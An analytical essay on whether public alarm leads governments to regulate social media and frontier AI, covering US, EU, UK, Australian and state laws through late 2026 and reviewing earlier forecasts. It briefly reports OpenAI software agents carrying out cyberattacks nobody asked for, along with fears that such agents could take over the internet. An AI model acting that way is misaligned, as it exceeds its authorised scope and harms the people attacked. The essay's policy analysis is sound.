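California passed a general privacy law in June 2018, three months after the Cambridge Analytica reports. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, had already collected enough signatures to put a stricter measure to the voters, and he withdrew it once legislators passed the law. A strict count would treat the law as already under way before the scandal. The case still fits Kingdon's theory well, because the scandal made an existing proposal harder to oppose, and Facebook stopped funding the campaign against it in April.

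In September 2022, a year after the Facebook documents appeared, California also required online services to consider children's safety in their designs. Utah followed in March 2023 with the first state law to require a parent's consent for a minor's social media account. More than a dozen states have now passed laws limiting minors' use of social media, but courts have blocked several of them. Utah replaced its law in 2024, and a federal judge blocked the new version that September. In March 2025, another judge struck down a similar law in Arkansas, but that November an appeals court let Florida enforce its ban on accounts for children under 14.

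Congress has held many hearings but passed no general law on children's safety on social media. Senators introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in February 2022, five months after the documents appeared. It would give platforms a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harms such as eating disorders and depression in young users. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024, in a package with a children's privacy bill, but the House never voted on it.

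The sponsors tried again in May 2025. The Senate unanimously passed the privacy bill on March 5, 2026, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2026), but it then stalled in the House. On June 29 the House passed its own package, the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117 (Roll Call, *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage*, 2026). A Senate committee unanimously approved the Kids Online Safety Act on August 5, according to Hagen (2026) in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*. By September, five years after the documents appeared, the two chambers still had not agreed on a text. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

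### Why Congress has passed so little

A bill usually has to pass a committee and a floor vote in each chamber and then get the president's signature. If it had an 80% chance at each of these five stages, independently of the others, its overall chance would be:

0.8⁵ = 0.33, or 33%

The real chance is lower when the chambers pass different versions, because they must then agree on one. In Britain, a government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually get its bill through, and the Online Safety Act survived two changes of prime minister. In Australia, the government lacked a Senate majority but had the opposition's support.

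Veto points can't be the whole explanation. The Digital Services Act needed a proposal from the Commission, a majority in the European Parliament and enough votes among 27 governments, yet it passed 22 months after it was proposed. EU proposals don't lapse at an election, though, and Commission staff can keep working on a draft for years after media coverage declines.

American legislators agreed that children needed protection and had enough votes to act, but they disagreed about the duty of care. The Kids Online Safety Act had 76 co-sponsors in the Senate in June 2026, more than the 60 votes needed to end debate. The KIDS Act passed the House with 267 votes, 11 more than the two-thirds majority its procedure required. Instead of a duty of care, the House bill requires "reasonable policies" against a shorter list of harms, such as sexual exploitation and drug sales. Marsha Blackburn, the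 Republican who sponsored the Senate bill, refused to accept a law without the stronger duty, according to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026).

The First Amendment makes that disagreement harder to settle because it protects most speech from government interference. Critics argue that platforms would meet a duty to prevent depression or eating disorders by removing lawful posts. Supporters answer that the duty concerns design features such as endless scrolling, not what people say. House Republicans rewrote the bill at least three times in two years, partly to help it survive in court, according to The Washington Times (2026). Democrats complained that each version lost important protections.

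Australia's constitution also protects political communication, though less broadly, and judges there heard the case after the law had been in effect for nearly 11 months. In the United States, the prospect of a lawsuit changed the bill before Congress passed it, and lawsuits then blocked many of the state laws that passed.

Lobbying probably also mattered. Meta reported spending more than $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024. NetChoice, an industry group, objected to both bills but called the House version a real improvement on the Senate's. Technology companies also lobbied in Brussels, London and Canberra, so lobbying alone can't explain the difference. Lobbying should work better where a company has to persuade only one committee chair or House leader to delay a bill. The biggest platforms are mostly American, so a strict law threatens fewer businesses in Europe or Australia, much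 as the halt to GM crops threatened few European farmers.

Disputes over state laws also complicated the bills. Children's groups didn't want a federal law to override stricter state laws, and the White House was divided over how far a deal should override state laws on AI, according to Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026). The June compromise in the House let states keep stricter rules, but Senator Maria Cantwell warned that the House bill could still help companies get lawsuits thrown out. Companies had already lost cases in New Mexico and California, which gives some support to Dickinson's view that courts can apply general laws to new harms, though those cases came long after the alarm began.

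Americans disagree even more about content. Democrats have often complained that platforms leave up too many false or hateful posts, while Republicans have complained that they remove too many conservative ones. In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws to stop large platforms from removing certain political posts, nearly the opposite of what many people alarmed by the 2016 election wanted. A poll showing that most Americans wanted social media regulated would not have revealed this disagreement. Children's safety partly avoids it because adults in both parties accept limits on what children may see that they would reject for themselves.

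### Narrow harms and diffuse ones

Narrow harms should lead to laws sooner than diffuse ones because people can identify the victims and the cause. Those victims can testify, and a story about one person is easier to remember than a statistic. A diffuse harm, such as a loss of trust in elections, affects many people a little, and nobody can say exactly whom it affected.

In April 2018 Congress made websites liable for knowingly helping sex traffickers. This came 15 months after a Senate report on Backpage, a site that carried advertisements for sex. Victims and their parents had testified, and the main association of internet companies had dropped its opposition. In 2025 Congress required platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent, including deepfakes. Both laws passed while the Honest Ads Act and general privacy bills failed.

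Other laws don't fit the pattern of regulation following harm to identifiable people. The Digital Services Act and the General Data Protection Regulation mostly concern harms spread across many people. In 2024 Congress ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or face a ban, out of concern that China could collect Americans' data or influence what they saw. Supporters had no individual victims to present. The first attempt to ban the app was in 2020, but the 2024 bill became law within two months of its introduction, attached to military aid for Ukraine and Israel. The first state drone laws also passed before many people could say that a police drone had watched them.

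The Kids Online Safety Act is the hardest case for the idea that identifiable victims lead to regulation. Its supporters include parents who blame social media for their children's deaths, and in February 2026 an installation in Los Angeles displayed pictures of 50 such children on large model smartphones. Few campaigns have had victims who were easier to identify, but the bill had not become law four years after it was introduced.

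Whether a rule passes may depend more on how broad the remedy is than on how widespread the harm is. A duty to remove a particular image affects few lawful users, and a warrant requirement affects only the police. A duty to prevent depression could change how every large platform works, so it has many more opponents. This would also explain why Britain could widen a no-fly zone within three months of Gatwick, although nobody had been injured. Australia's age limit is an exception, since it changed the rules for millions of children but passed within days. Both main parties had promised it before the bill existed.

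These cases are all well known, so they can't settle the question. A fair test would list the complaints made about platforms in a given year, classify each harm and remedy without looking at the outcome, and then count the laws that followed.

### How long each government took

The starting date can decide whether a forecast succeeds. The Digital Services Act came within five years of the Cambridge Analytica reports but almost six years after the 2016 election. It can't count as a response to the 2021 documents, because the Commission had already proposed it. Britain's Online Safety Act came more than five years after both of the first two surges of alarm, and the government had published a draft before the third. Under a strict five-year deadline, Britain would have no successes, despite having one of the broadest online safety laws in the world.

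Lags in the table are in months. "Earlier" means that the law, or a formal proposal for it, came before the surge.

| Jurisdiction | Measure | Level | From November 2016 | From March 2018 | From September 2021 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | General Data Protection Regulation, April 2016 | Statute | Earlier | Earlier | Earlier | In effect since May 2018 |
| EU | Digital Services Act, October 2022 | Statute | 71 | 55 | Earlier | Fully in effect since February 2024 |
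| UK | Online Safety Act, October 2023 | Statute | 83 | 67 | Earlier | Children's protections in effect since July 2025 |
| Australia | Minimum age law, November 2024 | Ban on accounts for under-16s | 96 | 80 | 38 | In effect since December 2025, with court challenges heard in November 2026 |
| California | Consumer privacy law, June 2018 | Statute, state | 19 | Earlier | Earlier | In effect since 2020 |
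| California | Children's design law, September 2022 | Statute, state | 70 | 54 | 12 | A judge blocked it in March 2025 |
| Utah | Parental consent law, March 2023 | Statute, state | 76 | 60 | 18 | Replaced in 2024, and a judge blocked the replacement |
| US Congress | First hearing with the companies or Haugen | Hearing or inquiry | 11 | 1 | 1 | Many more hearings since |
| US Congress | General law on children's safety on social media | Statute | None after 118 | None after 102 | None after 60 | The chambers had not agreed by September 2026 |

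## Artificial intelligence since 2023

Like social media companies, developers of artificial intelligence have mostly been able to release products without permission, so delays in regulation have favored them. Alarm grew after November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that writes essays and computer code on request. Governments have since responded at every level of the outcome ladder, but the United States, home to most of the leading developers, had no general law on AI safety in early December 2026.

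### Four warnings

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Elon Musk and many researchers signed it. That May, according to AFP's *Doomsday tech* (2026), hundreds of scientists and industry figures signed a statement that people should take the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics or nuclear war. The signers included the heads of the top American laboratories.

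In October 2025 the institute published another statement, asking for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and the public strongly supported building it. The signers ranged from Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, to Steve Bannon, an ally of President Trump.

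In September 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies asked for development to slow down. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left OpenAI for its rival Anthropic, had quit the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. A few days later, on September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development and described an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's software agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

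Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that democratic governments then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Musk agreed within about an hour, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed by that evening (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). As before the Asilomar conference, people developing the technology asked for restraint, but this time they had far more money at stake.

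The date of a statement may not mark the start of a surge of alarm, which may begin earlier or not happen at all. On September 15, *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat* (Brumfiel, 2026) described fears that had been surging over the past week, so the surge probably began before Amodei's essay. The 2025 statement may not have started a surge, since three months later *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) placed the peak of worry about AI in 2023 and 2024. That is only one executive's impression, but together the two sources suggest two surges, in the spring of 2023 and in September 2026.

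### How much concern rose

Stanford University's *AI Index Report* tracks mentions of AI in the world's legislatures. The 2024 edition counted 1,247 mentions for 2022 and 2,175 for 2023, a rise of 74%. The 2025 edition counted 1,557 for 2023 and 1,889 for 2024, a rise of 21%. Their 2023 counts differ by more than 600, so the two editions don't form one consistent series. Both show growing attention to AI, but not necessarily growing alarm.

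In Pew Research Center polls, the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, and it was still 50% in June 2025, when far more people were using AI. This counts against the idea of a tech panic cycle, in which concern fades as people get used to a technology.

Opinion was more evenly divided in California, where many of the companies are. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 48% of residents were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38% were optimistic or excited. By late 2026, 91% of Americans wanted the country to establish safety guardrails for AI and 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies, according to a Quinnipiac poll reported in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

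News coverage of AI is a poor independent predictor of regulation, because some of it is about regulation. Xian and colleagues found that English-language news stories about generative AI spiked around technical breakthroughs and policy debates.

### Who led the debate in Sweden

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, studied whether politicians or experts were leading the public debate about AI in Sweden. They searched the opinion pages of Swedish newspapers from January 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 pieces mainly about AI. Academics wrote 31 of them, people in business 15, politicians 14 and people at nongovernmental organizations 10. Academics and people in business co-wrote the other four.

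Three researchers then read the pieces and recorded whether the main argument concerned a present danger, such as biased facial recognition, a hypothetical or existential one, or no risk. The number of pieces rose sharply after ChatGPT came out, and most of the increase was in warnings about present dangers. Only 11 of the 74 concerned long-term risk. Academics wrote eight of those 11, and politicians wrote none. Computer scientists wrote 15 pieces, none of them about long-term risk. The four warnings by mathematicians were all written by the same person.

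The study by Bruinsma and colleagues is fairly good evidence that elite alarm about extinction came from a small group of experts, and that the politicians who would have to pass a law weren't repeating it in print. Its conclusion that academics, not politicians, are leading the debate goes beyond the evidence, because professors naturally write for opinion pages and politicians can also speak in parliament. The study's figures for politicians are also slightly inconsistent, since its breakdown by type of risk includes only 12 of their 14 pieces.

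### Quick responses and reversals

Nine days after the pause letter, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT went offline in Italy for four weeks. The authority was enforcing privacy law, partly because of a data leak two days before the letter appeared. Because of the timing, a list of alarms and outcomes could easily miscount the order as a result of the letter.

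China also moved quickly. In July 2023, four months after the letter, its regulators issued binding rules for companies that offer generative AI to the public. They had published a draft in April, and had made rules on deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) before ChatGPT came out. The 2023 rules require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", so fear of extinction is unlikely to explain them. Since September 2025, China has also required labels on AI-generated content.

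In the United States, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023, and in July seven companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. President Biden issued an executive order in October. The order told agencies to oversee AI through regulation, guidance and international cooperation, according to *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026). It also used a defense production law to require developers to report safety tests of their largest models.

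President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order as quickly as it was issued. But part of this order survived in the AI Safety Institute, which the government set up in November 2023 and which still exists after two changes of name (WilmerHale, *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). Downs expected agencies created at the height of an alarm to last in this way.

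The European Union's AI Act is the best-known statute on the technology. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, 23 months before the pause letter, so the surge didn't prompt it. The European Parliament passed it in March 2024. Bruinsma and colleagues write that the Commission moved swiftly in response to the debates after ChatGPT, but its proposal came before them. The surge may have influenced the duties for developers of general-purpose models that Parliament added in June 2023, although governments had been discussing such systems since 2021.

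The EU's AI Act bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behavior, and puts duties on developers of risky systems. Many of these duties were set to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

### Deepfakes and chatbots

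Governments have acted fastest on narrow harms. In January 2024 voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. Within three weeks the Federal Communications Commission ruled that a 1991 law on automated calls already covered voices made with AI. In 2025 Congress passed a law requiring platforms to remove intimate deepfakes, so far the clearest federal statute against a harm from generative AI. It came 26 months after the pause letter, but its supporters talked mostly about teenage girls whose classmates had made fake nude pictures of them.

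Many states have also restricted deepfakes. California and Texas passed laws on election deepfakes in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT was released. *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*, by Shapanka, reports that there are still no federal rules on election deepfakes and that no consensus is emerging among the state laws.

In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued a chatbot company over her son's suicide. A year later California required companies that offer companion chatbots to have a plan for users who express suicidal thoughts. Senator Josh Hawley's GUARD Act would restrict children's access to such chatbots. NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) identifies children's safety as one of the few areas where the parties might agree.

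### State laws on the most powerful models

In February 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California. The bill would have required developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, to test for catastrophic dangers and keep the ability to shut a model down. The legislature passed it in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, 18 months after the pause letter. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of how people used them.

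The same month, Newsom asked three experts to study the question. In the resulting report, Bommasani and colleagues took no position on any bill but favored more transparency, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, contained all three. Newsom signed it in September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The law requires large developers to publish their safety plans but doesn't require them to hire auditors. It came two and a half years after the letter, so a test that allowed only two years would have counted California as a case where alarm failed to predict regulation.

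New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the governor signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

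Legislators may also delay a law after passing it. In May 2024, Colorado passed a law making developers and users of AI responsible for preventing discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs and loans. In August 2025, legislators postponed these duties before they took effect.

The table measures each lag from the pause letter of March 2023.

| Response | Level | Date | Lag in months | What happened next |
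|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's order against ChatGPT | Ban, temporary | March 2023 | Less than 1 | Lifted after four weeks |
| US Senate hearing with Altman | Hearing or inquiry | May 2023 | 2 | Many more hearings |
| Companies' commitments at the White House | Non-binding guidelines | July 2023 | 4 | Voluntary |
| China's rules on generative AI | Binding agency rule | July 2023 | 4 | In effect since August 2023 |
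| Biden's executive order | Guidelines and a binding rule | October 2023 | 7 | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Statute, with some bans | March 2024 | Earlier | Commission proposed delays in November 2025 |
| Colorado's law on discrimination | Statute, state | May 2024 | 14 | Postponed in August 2025 |
| California's SB 1047 | Statute, state | Vetoed in September 2024 | None | Followed by SB 53 |
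| US law on intimate deepfakes | Statute | May 2025 | 26 | Platforms had a year to comply |
| California's SB 53 | Statute, state | September 2025 | 30 | In effect since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Statute, state | December 2025 | 33 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Statute, state | July 2026 | 40 | Audits from 2028 |
| General US law on AI safety | Statute | Not passed | None after 45 | Several proposals |

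### Attempts to override the states

While states were passing laws, the Trump administration and many Republican leaders tried to stop them. In 2025 they sought a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI in a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove it. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order can't repeal a state law by itself.

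Supporters argue that companies can't cope with 50 sets of rules. Opponents, including many Republicans, fear that Congress would block the states and then do nothing. Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, told NPR that Republican states such as Texas, Florida and Utah had led the way in holding technology companies accountable.

A federal law on AI could therefore leave the country with less regulation, as the 2016 food labeling law did for Vermont. Members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, and its first version would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). By December the political mood had changed, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that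 none of the three main bills on frontier AI would override stronger state laws.

### Congress after the September warnings

Trump dismissed the calls for regulation as a "conspiracy" two days after Amodei's essay, according to the Associated Press's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies could slow down on their own if they wanted to, while House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries demanded that Congress act immediately. However, the Republican leader of the Senate discussed possible legislation with a Democrat on the night of the essay.

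House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Most members left Washington that week to campaign. By the end of the month, *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) judged that Congress could plausibly pass only a weak measure on electricity costs before the election.

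Some of the legislative activity would have happened without the executives. Two days before Amodei's essay, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. Of the four best-known federal proposals, two were already public before the surge:

| Proposal | First public | What it would do |
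|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | July 2026, later revised | Set up evaluations of advanced models, without binding federal safety standards |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Early September 2026 | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced development |
| MONITOR Act | Early December 2026 | Require approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a draft | Early December 2026 | Put government evaluators inside companies, set safety standards and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow |

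None of these proposals has become law. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, so even if it passed quickly, it would change little before the middle of 2028. The September warnings may have made the two newer proposals stricter. Hashim and colleagues describe the SAFE AI Act as the first bill to deal directly with the pace of development, the subject of Amodei's essay.

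The White House has moved faster than Congress. By early December a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's licensing system would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. President Trump, who had dismissed the warnings, changed his position considerably in less than three months. It is hard to say why, because his party also lost an election during that time.

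In the November midterms Democrats won control of both chambers. With a few races still undecided, WilmerHale counted 256 Democrats and 169 Republicans in the House and 55 Democrats and 44 Republicans in the Senate. When the new Congress meets in January, its Democratic leaders will be able to call hearings and issue subpoenas without Republican help. Passing a law will be harder. On these counts, Democrats would need five Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end debate. Overriding a veto by Trump takes two-thirds of each chamber:

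House: 290 − 256 = 34 Republicans

Senate: 67 − 55 = 12 Republicans

More AI hearings will be weak evidence that a safety law is coming, because some hearings have little to do with the warnings about dangerous models. In the first week of December, committees in both chambers questioned the head of the chipmaker Nvidia about whether the company's chips had reached China. A simple count of AI hearings would include these.

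### Why broad support has not produced a federal law

Forty-five months without a statute is not unusually long. The EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act both took longer to pass after the Cambridge Analytica reports, and Congress still has not passed a general law on children's safety on social media. Part of the gap between opinion and law therefore needs no explanation specific to AI, though legislators and commentators have offered several.

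Competition with China is the reason Republican leaders give most often. Johnson told reporters that the United States would lose its lead under a moratorium. Amodei partly agrees, writing that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. Competition with China is a serious objection to a pause, but a much weaker one to making developers publish safety plans or report incidents, which California already requires of the same companies. China also has binding rules, though they mainly govern what chatbots may tell the public.

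The effect of lobbying is harder to assess. Thomas Massie, a Republican leaving the House, wrote that he didn't think Congress would "ever bite the hand that feeds it", according to Newsweek. Rival groups funded by the technology industry spent a lot of money on the 2026 elections, as Janssen (2026) describes in *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*. Investors and OpenAI's president funded a group that opposes strict state laws, while Anthropic gave $20 million to one that supports regulation. In California, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which failed, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which passed. SB 53 was also much milder, so we can't tell from these two cases how much lobbying mattered.

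The executives' statements in September seem to offer only a weak test of this explanation. Companies that might have blocked a law were now asking for one, and no law followed, but Congress met for only part of the next twelve weeks. Some observers also doubted that the companies meant it. David Sacks, a former Trump official, suspected that they wanted rules that would favor the largest laboratories. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Endorsing regulation in general also commits a company to little if it can still fight each bill.

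Party control explains the reversals well, since a Democratic president signed the 2023 order and a Republican one revoked it. It explains the lack of a federal statute less well, because Democrats held the Senate and the presidency in 2023 and 2024. A bipartisan Senate group spent months on the subject and in 2024 recommended at least $32 billion in spending on AI along with safeguards, but the Associated Press reports little follow-up. Republican states have also passed AI laws. The next Congress will provide only limited evidence of whether Democratic majorities make a difference, because the president will still be a Republican.

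Few voters may care enough about AI to change their vote. WilmerHale calls it a newly prominent issue in the midterms, while Smith (2026) writes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that it was rarely the headline issue. Both can be right, because candidates talked about AI mainly in connection with jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. A voter who worries about electricity bills may have no opinion on audits of frontier models. The 91% who want guardrails probably want very different rules from one another, as with social media.

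Many people also doubt the risks, or think the warnings concern the wrong ones. Trump called the concerns exaggerated. From the left, *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) argues that talk of an apocalypse draws attention away from data centers and military uses. Even Amodei, who had signed the extinction-risk statement, wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. If he was right, Congress had good reason to ignore the pause letter, though not necessarily to avoid all other action.

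Doubt of this kind should matter less after a visible accident. The OpenAI incident was a focusing event, and Hawley opened an investigation of the company the week before Amodei's essay. But nobody was hurt and the damage was small, so the incident was a much weaker focusing event than the Exxon Valdez spill.

These explanations are compatible, and the evidence isn't strong enough to rank them precisely. Congress probably hasn't ordered a pause mainly because of China and doubt about the risks. Milder bills have failed more because of the fight over state laws and the ordinary difficulty of passing anything. Nix (2026), in *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington*, likewise found that lawmakers were under growing pressure to act but couldn't agree on how.

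### Alarm and advocacy in the states

States passed one AI-related law in 2016, and by 2024 the number had risen to more than 131, according to Migineishvili and colleagues. Some of this growth started before the alarm of 2023. Bommasani and colleagues date state rules on automated decisions to a California law of 2018. State legislators were also interested in AI before ChatGPT, since many of their offices responded to emails about it in the 2021 experiment.

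State committees on AI don't seem to have been especially alarmed either. Migineishvili and colleagues found such committees in 31 states and analyzed the 18 that had published reports. The reports consistently emphasized benefits over risks, and their discussion of risks was often brief and vague. These committees advised legislatures but didn't write most of the laws, so legislators may have been more worried than the reports suggest.

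Laws on frontier models are more closely connected to the 2023 warnings, but much of that connection came through organized campaigners. In California, the outside groups that propose a bill and help write it are called its sponsors. One sponsor of SB 1047 was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction-risk statement. Treating the bill as an independent response to the statement would therefore count one campaign twice. Encode, a group founded by young activists, sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53.

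Advocacy and alarm were probably both needed to get a bill on catastrophic risk through a legislature. Following Kingdon's argument about policy windows, there might have been no bill ready when legislators became worried if campaigners had not been involved. Those campaigners would also have found it harder to get the bill passed without the warnings. The veto of SB 1047 suggests that advocacy and alarm were not enough, and that the governor also needed a milder proposal he could defend.

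Bereaved parents and their lawsuits did more to get chatbot laws passed than any open letter did, and the laws would probably have passed even if nobody had warned that AI could cause human extinction.

The frontier AI laws that came after California's are weaker evidence that alarm leads to regulation. The same is true of the countries now following Australia on social media. New York's governor used California's law as a model for changes to the RAISE Act, and by the time Illinois acted, the largest developers were already preparing to comply with both. A forecaster who counts these laws as three separate responses to alarm will overestimate how often alarm leads a state to regulate.

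## Forecasts of AI regulation and how to make one

In 2022 and 2023, two writers on AI risk made nearly opposite predictions about how governments would respond to alarm about AI. Enough has happened since then to check many of their predictions.

### Regulation by default

Matthew Barnett argued in an online essay in November 2023 that substantial AI regulation would probably come by default. He concluded that people worried about AI should focus on making the rules good rather than on making sure there were rules. He disputed the assumption, which he called "inattentive humanity", that society would ignore the danger until too late. In 2023 alone there had been the pause letter, the extinction statement, a congressional hearing, a British summit and President Biden's executive order. All this happened before AI had done much harm, so Barnett expected stricter and broader rules as it became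 more powerful.

His reasons were that people think ahead and often listen to experts, that AI would improve visibly over several years, and that it is natural to worry about AI killing everyone. He also wrote that society had adopted broad safety rules for many earlier technologies. He didn't count them, so this argument has the same selection problem as the lists of famous alarms.

Barnett's most specific prediction was a 60% to 90% chance that the United States would adopt AI safety rules before 2035 with sensible requirements for detecting deception by the most powerful models. For example, developers might have to test a model in a simulation or use a second model as a lie detector.

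Some readers replied that the measures of 2023 had taken hard work by people worried about extreme risks. One reader suggested looking at places where those people had little influence. China had regulated deepfakes and recommendation algorithms in 2022, and the EU had drafted its AI Act before many people worried about extinction. Both cases supported Barnett. But key parts of Biden's order seemed to reflect the campaigners' concerns. The reader concluded that governments would regulate AI anyway, though not necessarily in ways that prevent catastrophes.

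Barnett answered that there was little value in predicting what would happen without the campaigners, since they would almost certainly keep campaigning. That is a good defense of his forecast but a weaker one of his advice, because if regulation depends on campaigners, they can't safely assume it will come without them.

Barnett was right that governments would act. By December 2026, the EU, China and three American states had binding rules on advanced AI. He was wrong to expect steady progress, since Trump revoked Biden's AI order, which was Barnett's leading example, and Congress has passed no general safety law. Events in California also support the people who disagreed with Barnett, because campaigners sponsored both of the state's frontier AI bills. There are still eight years left to test his main prediction.

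### Warning shots

A warning shot is an accident or near miss that reveals a danger before something much worse happens. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Nate Soares (2022) argued that governments would probably waste such a warning. In early 2021 he had advised people to treat pandemic policy as practice for AI, but by 2022, he wrote, campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing". He reasoned that if COVID-19 didn't lead governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, they wouldn't manage the much harder task of coordinating on AI. Only a few scientists, often publicly funded, defended the virus research, while enormous economic forces would oppose limits on AI.

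One reply pointed out that the pandemic was a single case, and that governments had acted strongly after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and before the Y2K computer bug. A defender of Soares answered that Soares didn't think governments always fail, but thought AI would require them to perform better than they ever had. That standard is so high that almost no law governments are likely to pass could prove him wrong.

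The pandemic may also have been less likely to prompt regulation than Soares supposed, because the origin of the virus is still disputed and there was no agreed link between the research and the deaths. The United States did eventually suspend funding in 2025, but that was more than five years after the pandemic began and fell far short of a global ban. Soares was therefore more accurate about the speed of the response than about whether there would be one.

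AI provided a more direct test in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" in the policy debate afterward, especially among Trump officials who had spent months dismissing such dangers. On June 2, Trump signed an order for a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to models before release (Arnold & Porter, *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight*, 2026). The next week, the government banned foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a step the Brennan Center (2026) called chaotic.

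A warning that had injured nobody changed the policy of a reluctant White House within two months. This counts against Soares's view, although Congress did not pass a statute. One of his readers had suggested that a warning shot might persuade the leading laboratories to slow down even if policy stayed the same. That was close to what happened next, when their chief executives asked for a slowdown in September 2026. Warnings can still fail because, as *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* argues, experts disagree about what is happening while it happens.

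### The record of forecasting platforms

Forecasting platforms post narrower questions, with deadlines and written rules for deciding the answer. Users enter probabilities that the site combines, or they bet real or play money and the market price serves as the probability.

The forecasting platform Metaculus held a workshop on AI policy with the Future of Life Institute in 2023. The participants thought meaningful American action before 2027 was unlikely. They gave a 10% chance that computing power for training AI would be limited by 2025, or 30% if a moderate AI catastrophe happened first, so they expected warning shots to have more effect than Soares did. But on average, only five or six people answered each question.

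The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether the U.S. federal government would enact legislation that substantively regulates AI before 2026, excluding executive orders, research funding and general technology laws. The final forecast was 1%, and no such law passed. Traders on Manifold, which uses play money, were less accurate on a similar question, *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?*, which covered laws or orders against releasing dangerous frontier models. Copies of the site show a probability of 41% in January 2025 and 15% that July, and the answer was no. Metaculus asked in 2023 whether the US or California would require licenses to train large AI models. The forecast was 10%, and neither government required them.

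Forecasters did worse at predicting state laws. In July 2025 Manifold's traders gave California a 47% chance of passing an AI safety bill that year, two months before Newsom signed one. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* later found that the strictest state bills had failed while modest ones close to industry practice became law.

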